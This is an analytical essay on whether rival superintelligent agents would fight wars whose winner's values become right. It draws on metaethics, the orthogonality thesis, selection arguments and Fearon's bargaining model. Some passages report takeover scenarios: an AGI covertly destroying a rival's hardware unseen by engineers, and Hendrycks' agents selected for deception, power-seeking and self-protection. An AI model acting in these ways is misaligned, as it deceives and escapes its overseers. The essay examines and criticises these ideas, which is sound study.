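# Whether superintelligent agents would fight wars whose winners decide which values count as right

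## The claim and the five steps it depends on

A superintelligent agent is an AI system that pursues goals and far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Writers on the long-run future of AI have asked what would happen if several such agents coexisted and had incompatible goals. One possible answer is that they would fight, one would win decisively, and the winner's values would from then on be the right ones.

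The claim combines a prediction that superintelligent agents would go to war with a moral thesis that the winner's values would be right. The prediction is of the same kind as a forecast that two states will fight over a border. The moral thesis belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

Either can be true without the other. The agents might fight until only one remained, and the survivor might have terrible values. Someone could also believe that victory makes right but expect the agents to divide the available resources by treaty instead of fighting. Some existing research considers war on its own. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies a bargaining model of war to conflict between AI systems and people, and traces the danger to poor information and to promises that neither side can trust.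 Such a model depends on what each side wants, knows and can credibly promise, but not on whose values are correct.

### The five steps

For the whole claim to be true, five things have to hold:

1. Several superintelligent agents with conflicting values exist at once.
2. They fight instead of settling.
3. One of them wins decisively, so that no rival can resist or undo its choices.
4. The winner's values last.
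5. Those values are thereby right.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical predictions, so evidence can count for or against each of them. Step 1 fails if one agent gets so far ahead that no rival ever appears, or if the agents want much the same things. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, is relevant to whether they would. Step 2 fails if the agents realize that a war would destroy resources they could have shared, and make a deal instead. Step 3 fails if the war ends in a stalemate or ruins everyone. Step 4 fails if the winner later changes its aims, splits into factions or builds successors that want something else.

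Step 5 is philosophical and depends mostly on the word "thereby", which means that winning is what makes the winner's values right. This is a stronger claim than that a winner might happen to have good values, just as a country with fair laws might happen to win a war. If winning makes values right, the claim also needs those values to last. Otherwise, when the victor fell, the next victor's values would become right instead, and the correct answer to a question such as whether cruelty is wrong would depend on who had won most recently.

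Each empirical step presupposes the ones before it, so the way to combine them is to multiply conditional probabilities:

P(steps 1 to 4) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3)

The vertical bar means "given". The numbers below are invented, only to show the arithmetic. If each step has a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%. If each step has an 80% chance, the product is about 41%, and at 90% it is about 66%. For the whole sequence to have a 50% chance, each step would need a probability of about 84%.

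The chance of war is estimated on the assumption that rival agents exist, so that doubt about their existence is counted only once. If there is a 50% chance that rivals exist and a 50% chance of war between them if they do, the overall chance of such a war is 25%. Multiplying that 25% by the 50% chance that rivals exist would count the same doubt twice.

A small product of probabilities also deserves some suspicion, because anyone can make a forecast look unlikely by splitting it into many pieces and giving each a modest probability. The 6% here illustrates how doubts accumulate and is not an estimate. Even as an estimate, it would not be the chance that a single set of values ends up governing the future. An agent that never had a rival could bring that about without fighting, and several agents could do so by agreeing to pursue a compromise between their goals.

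Adding a fifth factor to this product for step 5 would be a mistake. The first four steps are events in a sequence, whereas step 5 is the principle that if a set of values wins a war of this kind, winning makes it right. That principle is true or false whether or not any war takes place, and counting wars could not settle it. A person who is unsure about it may put their confidence at 50%, but that figure measures their doubt about a philosophical argument. It does not mean that victory would make the winning values right in half of the futures that contain a war. Evidence about the war does not support the principle either, so someone who became 99% sure of steps 1 to 4 would have no more reason than before to accept step 5.

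### What "count as right" can mean

Some of the claim's plausibility comes from the phrase "count as right", which has at least three meanings. A set of values may count as right because people believe it, because law and institutions enforce it, or because it is true.

If an agent whose only goal is to cover all land with solar panels won a war, it could teach the survivors to approve of the panels, or alter their minds until they did. It could also write the goal into every statute and have every court uphold it. Its values would then count as right in the senses of belief and enforcement, but this would not settle whether it is good to cover all land with solar panels.

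People often rely on this distinction. Many societies once enforced slavery by law, and many of their members thought it proper. People now say that slavery was wrong even then, knowing that it was legal. Those who complain of victor's justice, meaning that the winners of a war judge the losers by rules they do not apply to themselves, also assume a standard other than the one the winners enforce.

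*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes a related distinction for designers of AI systems. They could align a system with values, understood roughly as facts about what is good or bad and what agents ought to promote, or with a community's beliefs about value. The paper notes that philosophers disagree about whether objective values exist, and suggests that it may be prudent to work with a community's moral beliefs whether or not they do. This advice makes sense only if a community's beliefs about value can differ from the facts.

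Step 5 concerns truth, which raises the main division in metaethics. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes or wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives a version adapted to AI, in which moral values do not depend on the details of human, extraterrestrial or AI nature, so a machine could discover them much as it might discover a theorem. The paper adds that, even then, what these values are and how anyone finds them remain open questions.

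Moral antirealism is the family of views that deny moral realism. Its members differ a good deal:

- Relativism makes moral truth depend on a culture or a standpoint.
- Constructivism makes it the outcome of some procedure of reasoning or agreement.
- Expressivism takes moral statements to voice attitudes instead of describing facts.
- Error theory holds that moral statements do try to describe facts, and that they all fail because there are no such facts.

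Even if realism rules out step 5, antirealism does not establish it, so an antirealist who accepts the step needs a separate argument for it. Denying that morality is independent of all minds does not imply that the strongest mind gets to decide what is right. Most antirealists still criticise powerful people. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) provides a small example. It describes moral realism as a highly contested view, and its author is very sceptical of realism yet argues about the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

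### Where the claim comes from

No single author appears to have made the whole claim. Its parts occur separately in forum posts, a computer game, a novel and a few works of argument, each at most a partial precursor.

The closest match to the image of a war over values comes from *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri*, a 1999 strategy game in which seven human factions with rival ideologies land on a planet in another star system and compete to control it. A short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, uses the game to discuss superintelligence. Late in the game the factions approach a singularity, a point at which technological change runs away from human control. According to the post, whichever faction gets there first will have an outsized influence on the resulting superintelligence's utility function, the ranking of outcomes it acts on. Every faction therefore has a reason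 to stop the others from getting there first, and they fight with antimatter bombs and worse weapons.

The post compares this with dath ilan, a fictional world invented by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Dath Ilan*, by Yudkowsky and Ravid, describes it as a parallel Earth whose technology is no better than ours but whose society is much better at coordination. *review planecrash* reports that its people pay very large sums for teaching methods that let the average child learn the mathematics of cooperation at a younger age. Apart from any moral objection, they find war puzzling because they cannot see why intelligent parties would fight when all of them could do better by signing enforceable treaties and dividing up what the fighting would have destroyed. The post's author guesses that dath ilan would design its superintelligence so that no group gained by racing to finish first, since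 the technology would leave everyone with far more to share.

The post therefore describes the war over values to argue against expecting it. The combatants in the game are also human factions, not superintelligent agents, and they fight for control over the values that a machine will inherit. Of the three meanings above, this is enforcement. The post does not argue that the winning faction's ideology would become true.

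*Aligned to whom?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, rejects the game's premise that whoever first builds a superintelligence gets to decide what to do with it. On this view, the builders would not own the machine, and the machine would end up with the planet. If that is correct, none of the factions in *Alpha Centauri* could win what they are fighting over, although their mistaken belief that they can win it could still start the war.

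An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer who uses the name A. Nobody describes a war fought by the machines themselves. The machines are artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, usually understood as AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. A. Nobody predicts that an advanced system would hide from its rival, map the rival's hardware and backups, and then destroy them all in a single strike. Human engineers would see only an unexplained system failure. A. Nobody grants that some systems might prefer to cooperate, but argues that if even one were built to hunt the others, striking first would be the safest policy for all of them. This argument covers the first three steps and partly covers the fourth, because the winner would also prevent new rivals from appearing. A. Nobody admits to speculating but still calls the war nearly certain, which is more confidence than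 a chain of assumed motives can support. The winner in this argument is simply the last system left, and it doesn't need moral authority to win.

In an older and better-known forecast, humans fight on both sides. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, predicts a conflict late in this century over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines with godlike intelligence. The Cosmists want to build them, some as a kind of religious duty. The Terrans want to prevent it, because artilects might come to see people as pests. A third group, the Cyborgs, wants to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. De Garis expects war because the Terrans have to act before the artilects exist, since afterwards they would certainly lose, and the Cosmists can work this out and arm themselves in advance.

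De Garis expects billions of deaths, a figure he gets by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (about 1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). At best, such a curve indicates how deadly a major war would be if one happened, and three wars are weak evidence even for that. He also reports that the audiences he polls usually split between 60/40 and 40/60 on whether humanity should build artilects (superintelligent machines), which he takes as a sign of how bitter the dispute will become. The war he predicts is about values, and it involves an incentive to strike first. But it is a war between humans about whether artilects should exist, and he does not argue that winning would make a side right. He asks philosophers to take up the ethical questions.

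The closest precedent for the moral half of the claim is a novel, Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998). According to Publishers Weekly's review, it takes place in the 24th century, after a near-catastrophic clash between humanity and a society of former humans who uploaded themselves into computers and settled on Jupiter. The heroine belongs to a military force that guards against these post-humans. HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (53)* (2020) adds that the force is planning a pre-emptive strike on them without understanding their goals or view of the world.

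In *The Cassini Division*, the heroine's society lives by a doctrine called the True Knowledge. The Bactra Review's piece on the novel reprints the central passage, which includes the sentence "Might makes right, and power makes freedom." Under this doctrine, people are free to do whatever is in their power, and they should pit their strength against each other where their interests conflict and work together where they coincide.

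The lines around "might makes right" make it doubtful that the phrase means step 5, although it sounds exactly like step 5 on its own. The passage also says that nothing matters except what matters to you, and that the doctrine's followers have replaced morality with convention. If so, the winner of a war gets its way, but there is no further fact about rightness for the war to settle. The True Knowledge may therefore be less a theory of what makes values right than a decision to stop asking that question. MacLeod may not endorse the doctrine in either form. The Bactra reviewer rather doubts that he does, based on the novelist's posts to an online discussion group.

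Decades earlier, in *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis described the lasting rule of one set of values as a disaster. He imagines a generation that masters human nature so completely that it can choose the values of everyone who comes after it. The few people who make this choice, whom he calls the "conditioners", know how to produce a conscience and decide which kind to produce. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the book in a series of essays on AI and control, and points out that people who succeeded in controlling the goals of advanced AI could end up in much the same position.

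The conditioners achieve what step 4 describes without a war, and they make their values count as right in the sense that everybody believes in them. Lewis, a moral realist, denies that this makes the values right. He held that cultures across the world had recognised a single objective morality, which he called the Tao. In his view, conditioners who shape their descendants without being bound by the Tao are tyrants, and their power over what later generations believe makes the tyranny complete.

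## Whether several superintelligent agents would hold conflicting values

The first of the five steps is that several superintelligent agents with conflicting values exist at once. Many machines may count as only one agent, however. In an Oxford lecture summarised by Nathan Gardels for *Noema Magazine*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explained that many copies of one digital model can run on separate hardware and pool what they learn. A thousand such copies could all want the same outcome and have nothing to fight about. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that it may make more sense to tell software agents apart by their final values, meaning what they want for its own sake, than by their bodies or memories. By that measure, a thousand copies working towards one outcome are a single agent and don't meet the claim's requirement of at least two.

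### Whether there would be more than one

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects many advanced AIs. He thinks it more likely that AI agents will spread gradually and improve task by task than that one of them will leap from incompetence to mastery of everything. Armies, companies and private users will also adapt AI to their different purposes. These are good reasons to expect many AI systems, but weaker reasons to expect several superintelligent agents, because a world could contain millions of useful AIs and one that is far more capable than the rest.

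In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge calls the two possibilities "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". In the monotheist story, one system repeatedly improves itself, using its new abilities each time, and leaves every rival behind. Millidge thinks this would require returns to intelligence that do not diminish, whereas most real-world returns do. If each further gain in intelligence is worth less than the last, the leader slows down and others can catch up.

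Even if the leading developers are close together today, they may not stay close. A rival that follows the same path three months behind the leader always lacks three months' worth of progress if the pace is steady. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if nobody agrees to slow AI down. At ten times the present pace, a rival three months behind would lack what now takes two and a half years to achieve. Rendall and colleagues warn that one state could gain a decisive advantage if AI systems speed up their own development in this way. They also report the objections that espionage might make any advantage short-lived and that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they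 change much.

Several agents could also become one without fighting. Millidge points out that AIs may be able to merge, which humans cannot do, and that once a single agent had no rivals, the situation would be hard to reverse. He therefore expects this outcome to become more likely over time. But signal delays limit how large a unified mind can usefully be. Signals take minutes to cross a structure built around a star and years to reach the next star, so distant colonies would have to make their own decisions, and their values might diverge.

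### What the orthogonality thesis shows

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis removes one reason to expect several superintelligent agents to want the same things, because it holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A mind could use that skill to cure diseases, count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate digits of pi forever. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind might not have room for very complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

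In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was, for example, could do little to pursue it.

Armstrong's argument starts from any goal whose achievement can be measured. A designer can turn such a goal into a reward signal, a number that goes up as the goal comes closer. Theorists have described an ideal agent called AIXI that maximises whatever reward signal it receives at least about as well as any other agent could. AIXI is impossible to build because no computer could carry out its calculations. But if an agent like AIXI had the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue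 the same goal, it would produce a highly capable one. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to make claims that Armstrong finds extraordinarily strong. They have to say that for some goals this design project must fail, that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to build such a machine would fail too, and that no training or evolution could ever produce one.

This is a persuasive argument about what is possible, though it will not convince every opponent. AIXI maximises reward by definition, so nothing it learns could give it a different aim. Some philosophers think real minds are different, and that a mind that understood enough would give up a worthless goal.

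The thesis is also about which agents could exist, not which ones people will build. A commenter on a forum essay about the thesis says some combinations of intelligence and goals are much easier to build than others. Armstrong likewise expects the first AIs to come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals. If every developer trained on similar human writing and sold to similar customers, their agents might have similar values even if the thesis is true.

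Superintelligent agents could have conflicting goals because their owners are rivals, even if the agents developed no strange values of their own. Rendall and colleagues think that states and leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. Two governments could use identical training methods to produce two perfectly obedient systems that still had opposed goals, because each would be trying to do what its own government wanted.

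### The argument from moral truth

Agents that start with different values might still reason their way to the same ones. The forum essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that if moral realism is true, a mind far beyond the best human thinkers would see which things are worth pursuing and, being rational, would pursue them.

The essay uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man plans carefully for his own comfort but does not care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, so he prefers agony on a Tuesday to a slight ache on a Wednesday. The essay argues that a fully rational person would give up this preference, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that a superintelligence would likewise realise that paperclips are not worth making for their own sake. If every superintelligent agent reasoned this way, they would all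 replace their original goals with the same correct ones.

Vincent Müller and his co-author Cannon reach a similar conclusion from the definition of superintelligence. Such a system would far exceed humans in ethics, among other fields, so it should be much better at thinking about right and wrong. They imagine an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. If it can work out that it will not win once somebody switches it off, they ask why it could not also work out that it is better to keep a promise than to break it.

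*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, replies that an agent needs a standard for comparing goals. As long as an AI is a paperclip maximiser, it judges goals by how many paperclips they would lead to. If it considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, the answer is almost always that its current goal would lead to more paperclips. Häggström adds that for an agent that cares only about Go, "better" means "leads to more wins". In that sense it is false that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, and a very intelligent agent would avoid believing it.

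The point about the word "better" settles little, because the agent could also learn what people mean by it and agree that keeping promises is better in that sense. It would then have to care. The point about standards is more serious, but Häggström concedes that it is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have paperclips as a stable final goal, which the realist argument denies.

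Häggström then splits the realist argument into three premises: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", since philosophers dispute every part of it. If someone gave the first premise a probability of 85% and each of the others 80%, given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 54% chance of succeeding. Those figures are illustrative, but the forum essay reaches a similar estimate, giving the orthogonality thesis a credence of about 50%.

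Hendrycks gives a similar list but adds that the true morality must be good for humans. That condition matters for human safety, but the agents could agree without it. If they all concluded that they should fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, they might replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure per unit of matter, and they would not need to fight each other over whether to do it.

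#### Whether there are moral truths

The forum essay's author gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true, then raises this to 92.5% with a wager. The author says nothing matters if realism is false, so it may be reasonable to act as though it were true. The author gives this wager a 50% chance of being sound, and therefore counts only half of the remaining 15% against realism. This is a mistake in a prediction of what machines will do, because a wager can give people a reason to ignore a possibility when they make decisions, but it does not make that possibility less likely. Commenters also reject the claim that nothing matters if realism is false, since an antirealist can still think everyone's death would be terrible.

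If moral realism is false, the argument from moral truth fails, but agreement remains possible. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests that AIs could follow a compromise among the moral theories that people would accept after ideal reflection. Each theory would get votes in proportion to its support, as in a parliament. This would produce shared values if every agent cared about what reflective humans would want. But an agent that cared only about paperclips could work out the compromise just as accurately and ignore it.

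#### Whether a superintelligence could know them

The forum essay compares morality with mathematics. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but it also gave them a general ability to reason, which they used to discover facts that did not help them have children. An AI clever enough to take over the world would know calculus. On this view, it would be odd if such an AI could learn every kind of abstract truth except moral truths.

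A commenter replies that morality, like geometry, might have axioms that can be denied without contradiction. For centuries geometers treated Euclid's parallel postulate as obvious, but mathematicians later found consistent geometries in which it is false. The assumption that the happiness of others matters might be a moral axiom of this kind. Two agents that started from different axioms could then reason flawlessly and never agree.

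In the companion piece *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks superintelligence might or might not bring this ability by default. Reasoning may only make an agent's beliefs more coherent, in which case an agent with mistaken starting points would become more consistent but stay wrong. A perfect follower of Kant, who judges actions by whether they respect rational beings, might be just as good a philosopher as a perfect utilitarian, who tries to produce as much well-being as possible.

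Two equally intelligent agents could reach different moral conclusions if only one of them is conscious, because a mind that has never felt pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that AIs would learn the relevant intuitions from human writing, and suggests using conscious AIs for moral reflection if only they can do it properly.

Getting most moral questions right might not be enough to prevent conflict. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* gives an example from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Totalists want the greatest possible sum of well-being. Critical-level theorists think an extra happy life makes the world better only if it is happy enough. If creating enormous numbers of barely happy lives maximises the sum, a totalist might think the critical-level theorist's ideal universe achieves about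 1% of the possible value. The critical-level theorist might think the totalist's ideal universe is worse than an empty one. Two benevolent agents that agreed about nearly everything else could therefore have strongly opposed plans for the same galaxies.

#### Whether knowing them would be enough

The third premise is the hardest to defend. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could know every moral truth and not be moved to act on any of them. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume's view. A belief about what is good might motivate an agent somewhat, but the agent could also have a much stronger desire for something else. Or moral truths might move everyone who fully understands them, but full understanding might require some faculty that a brilliant planner can lack.

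Bostrom and the forum essay can agree about Parfit's hedonist, who ignores pain on Tuesdays, and still reach opposite conclusions, because they define intelligence differently. Bostrom grants that the hedonist may be irrational, but thinks he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants. The forum essay treats that skill as part of a general ability to reason, and predicts that an agent with the whole ability will respond to moral reasons. Defining a superintelligence as fully rational would make the essay's conclusion true, but would not show whether the most powerful machines will be rational in that demanding sense. A war requires powerful agents, and Bostrom's kind of intelligence is enough to make an agent powerful.

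Human experience doesn't settle the matter. Critics of the essay point to intelligent psychopaths. The author replies that many people fail to do what they know they should because their will is weak, and that a fully rational AI would not have this weakness. Hendrycks argues instead that because selfish motives often outweigh moral ones in humans, they might do so in AIs too. Rendall and colleagues also say that nobody can be sure a superintelligence would act on its moral insights, citing an earlier paper by their co-author Leonard Dung, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024).

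An agent might also conclude that its own well-being is worth pursuing without extending that conclusion to others, as egoists do. The forum essay's author thinks the agent would go on to see the distinction between itself and others as arbitrary, but admits that this is controversial. The author considers an egoistic AI tolerable for human safety, but egoism would be bad for agreement between agents. If every agent became an egoist, they would all accept the same theory, but each would want the available resources for itself.

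The Forethought essays recommend giving power only to AIs that developers have made coherent, interested in moral truth and willing to change their values. They do not claim that any superintelligence would become moral by itself. Other developers could build agents that guard their original goals, and Bostrom argues that many agents would do this without being told to, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future.

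Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström imagines an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If the realist argument is right, every path ends at the same point. According to the orthogonality thesis, paths could end almost anywhere. There might instead be a moderate number of end points, each attracting the agents that start near it. Agreement would then be more common than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but two agents that started near different end points would be enough for a conflict.

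### What agreement between present models would show

Today's language models seem to agree about many moral questions. *Can AI do philosophy?* notes that they regard pointless, intense pain as bad. It rates their philosophical answers below those of doctoral students but above those of most undergraduates. If models agreed more as they became more capable, that might look like early evidence that intelligence leads to shared values.

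Similar training is a simpler explanation for this kind of agreement. Companies train language models on large amounts of human writing and then train them further to give answers that people find acceptable. Models trained this way would probably give similar moral answers whether or not moral truths exist. More capable models may simply be better at reproducing what they all learned from.

It is also unclear how far a model's answers reveal its goals. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog says that current AIs lack consistent and stable preferences, and makes coherence a condition for giving them more power. A model whose preferences change from one conversation to the next has no settled goal to compare with another model's. A model's statements about pain also don't show whether it would give something up to prevent it.

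*Can AI do philosophy?* describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that would provide better evidence. Developers would build several superintelligences that form beliefs in deliberately different ways. One might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another on simple theories. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, then ask the best performers about ethics. Agreement among those systems would be stronger evidence because they would have reached it by different methods. If they had all learned from the same human writing, however, they might still share its mistakes. Even a perfect result would not show whether the systems would act on their beliefs, because the plan tests only the beliefs themselves.

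### What competition would select

Competition might also make the agents alike, even without moral insight. In Gardels's summary, Hinton expects competing superintelligences to undergo something like survival of the fittest. He expects those that gather the most resources to become the most intelligent, and the need for self-preservation to favor aggression, until the most powerful win.

Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that later generations resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs could meet these conditions without having offspring, because developers copy and modify successful designs. This process doesn't require fighting. Web browsers went through something similar when users abandoned Internet Explorer and rival companies imitated Chrome. Hendrycks fears that an AI agent with the rule "don't get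 caught breaking the law" will usually outperform one that never breaks the law, because it has more options. Over many generations, the agents that spread would tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and good at protecting themselves.

Hendrycks calls these agents selfish, meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend. An agent that wanted to cover the Earth with solar panels could be selfish in this sense if it copied itself aggressively to build them. His argument therefore implies that successful agents will behave in similar ways, but leaves their final goals fairly open.

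The philosopher Nick Land thinks superintelligent agents would converge on final goals as well as instrumental ones. Most writers treat self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources as instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost anything else it might want. Land argues that these drives are the only final goals that last, and that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will beat any that serves an outside purpose. But an agent with an outside purpose could also improve itself first. If it wanted to build solar panels but had to become more intelligent to do so safely, it could spend as much effort on self-improvement as its rival and build the panels later. It would still want the panels, so competition would not necessarily remove its original goal. Agents that found this competition wasteful might also agree to limit it, if they could enforce the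 agreement.

If selection did make every agent selfish, they would probably have more to fight over. Suppose two agents both want the universe to contain as much intelligence as possible and do not care whose it is. They share a goal, so either could hand its computers to the other if the other would use them better. If each instead wants to maximise its own intelligence, their goals can be described in the same words, but each wants the computers for itself. Even exact copies of one agent could come into conflict if each cared about itself in particular.

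Hendrycks thinks that unchecked evolution could leave AIs "locked in perpetual conflict". He also expects AIs to cooperate with one another more readily than with humans, because they would be more alike and could do more for each other. Both could happen at once, as they do among chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack other troops. AIs that had evolved in rival groups might do the same. They would all value loyalty to their own group, and that shared value would bring the groups into conflict.

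Millidge is more hopeful about competition. He points out that it produced humans, with their capacity for friendship and sense of fairness, because groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't. Anger at cheats and respect for promises help keep such groups together. Competition also doesn't make all competitors alike. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain very diverse, partly because when one kind becomes common, others can gain by specialising in countering it. Plankton have no values, so their diversity is evidence that competitors can stay varied, but only a hint about what those competitors would want.

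According to Millidge, values that humans would recognise develop only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that several together can restrain any one. They need opportunities to gain from working together, enough communication to arrange it, and ways to catch cheats. They have to meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. They also need limited computing power, so that they do better by following a rule such as "do not steal" than by calculating in each case whether theft would succeed.

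Superintelligent agents might not meet all of these conditions. One might become stronger than all the others combined. Agents with enough computing power might work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them, and cooperate without valuing honesty. Other differences from humans could reduce conflict. If AIs could read each other's code or internal states, deceiving one another might be almost impossible, and merging could remove some conflicts.

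Commenters on the talk think Millidge expects too much convergence. One argues that evolution could have found several different sets of drives that get humans to produce more humans. Another grants that machines might develop trust and coalitions, but sees no good reason to think these would include humans. The claim about war depends more on whether they would include rival machines. Agents can learn from competition to cooperate with those who are useful to them and still have different final goals.

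Millidge gives the example of one AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers. Humans want many different things, so people who disagree can often trade something one values less for something the other values more. The two AIs would have much less scope for this. Their conflict is still limited, because the paperclip maximiser objects to staplers only for using up metal, and would object equally to anything else that did.

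## Why agents that disagree usually do better by bargaining than by fighting

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a stapler maximiser want the same stock of metal, and each has an army of machines. If they fight, some of the metal ends up as weapons and wreckage. Whoever wins, both would have been better off agreeing to that outcome without a war, since even the loser would have kept what it spent on fighting. The fictional people of dath ilan find war puzzling for this reason.

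In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders who take the losses from war into account would ever fight. He set aside wars that leaders start because they are irrational, or because they benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. His question suits superintelligent agents, since they would presumably make fewer reasoning errors than human leaders and would bear their own losses.

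### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B both want a prize of size 1, such as all the metal. If they fight, A wins it all with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, the war reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, both measured as fractions of the prize. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

Now suppose they could agree that A gets a share x and B gets the rest. A does better by agreeing if x is more than p − a. B does better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + b. Both therefore prefer the agreement to war whenever

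p − a < x < p + b

These settlements make up the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so the range exists whenever fighting causes any loss.

If A has a 60% chance of winning and the war would reduce A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.15, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. Both do better than fighting under any deal that gives A a share strictly between 0.50 and 0.75. A share of 0.60, for example, leaves A 0.10 better off than war would and B 0.15 better off.

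In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 however they like, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

This result undermines a common explanation of war, that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. Suppose A currently holds only 0.30 of the prize in the example above. War is worth 0.50 to A, so A would rather fight than keep that share. But B could offer A 0.55 and keep 0.45, which would leave both better off than war, since B expects only 0.25 from fighting. An explanation of war between rational agents must therefore show what prevented them from agreeing on new terms, as well as why one of them was dissatisfied with the old ones.

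In this model, losses from fighting are measured relative to the stakes. If two agents were fighting over thousands of galaxies, a few lost planets might be a tiny fraction of the prize. With losses of 0.001 each and the same odds, the range of deals would run only from 0.599 to 0.601. Both agents would still prefer any deal in that range to war, but they would have much less to lose if negotiations failed.

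### What the result assumes

Fearon's result assumes that neither side likes gambling with the prize. An agent that dislikes risk will accept a smaller share to avoid war. Suppose each agent values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as the whole. If each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, and fighting destroys and uses up nothing, war is worth the same to each agent as a guaranteed quarter. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each agent more than a quarter.

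Some goals would make an agent like risk. An agent that wanted to run one enormous computation might need nearly all the available resources and have little use for half of them. If two agents each valued a share of the resources at the square of its size, with the whole worth 1, and each had even odds of winning a war but would lose 0.05 in value by fighting, each would demand at least 67% of the resources, and no division could satisfy both. They could instead hold a lottery for all the resources with the same odds as the war, which would avoid the losses from fighting.

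Lotteries also help when the prize is hard to divide. Fearon discusses the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Only one man could be king at a time, but in principle the two could have taken turns, or one side could have paid the other to withdraw. Governments have settled territorial questions with money, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts instead of fighting over them. Fearon therefore doubts that many issues are indivisible by nature, and thinks domestic politics more often makes them so. A compromise between the two Spanish candidates would have violated too many conventions to work in domestic politics, but superintelligent agents might have no such conventions.

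Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, in which one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal that would benefit both. Before the draw, the lottery is better than war for both agents, even though the prize is indivisible. But after the draw, the loser may prefer to fight for the prize instead of handing it over.

The agents also have to agree roughly on the odds. In the $100 example, two people who were each certain of winning would value the fight at $80, and neither would accept less. In the metal example, suppose A puts its chance of winning at 60% and B puts its own at 70%. A demands at least 0.50 and B at least 0.55, which add up to more than the whole prize. No split satisfies both when their estimates add up to more than 100% plus the total losses from the war, which are 25% of the prize here.

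According to Fearon, fully rational agents with the same information should agree on each side's odds of winning a war. Human analysts may disagree because war is too complicated for them to predict, but more intelligent agents should be able to predict it better. Such agents could still disagree if each had secrets about its own strength and a reason to bluff.

Finally, the result assumes that the agents do not enjoy fighting for its own sake. A slight taste for fighting would not always rule out a deal. If A enjoyed the war enough to turn its cost of 0.1 into a benefit of 0.1, A would demand at least 0.70, and B would still give up as much as 0.75 to avoid fighting. If A's benefit were 0.2, A would demand at least 0.80, which is more than B would give up, so no peaceful division would be acceptable to both.

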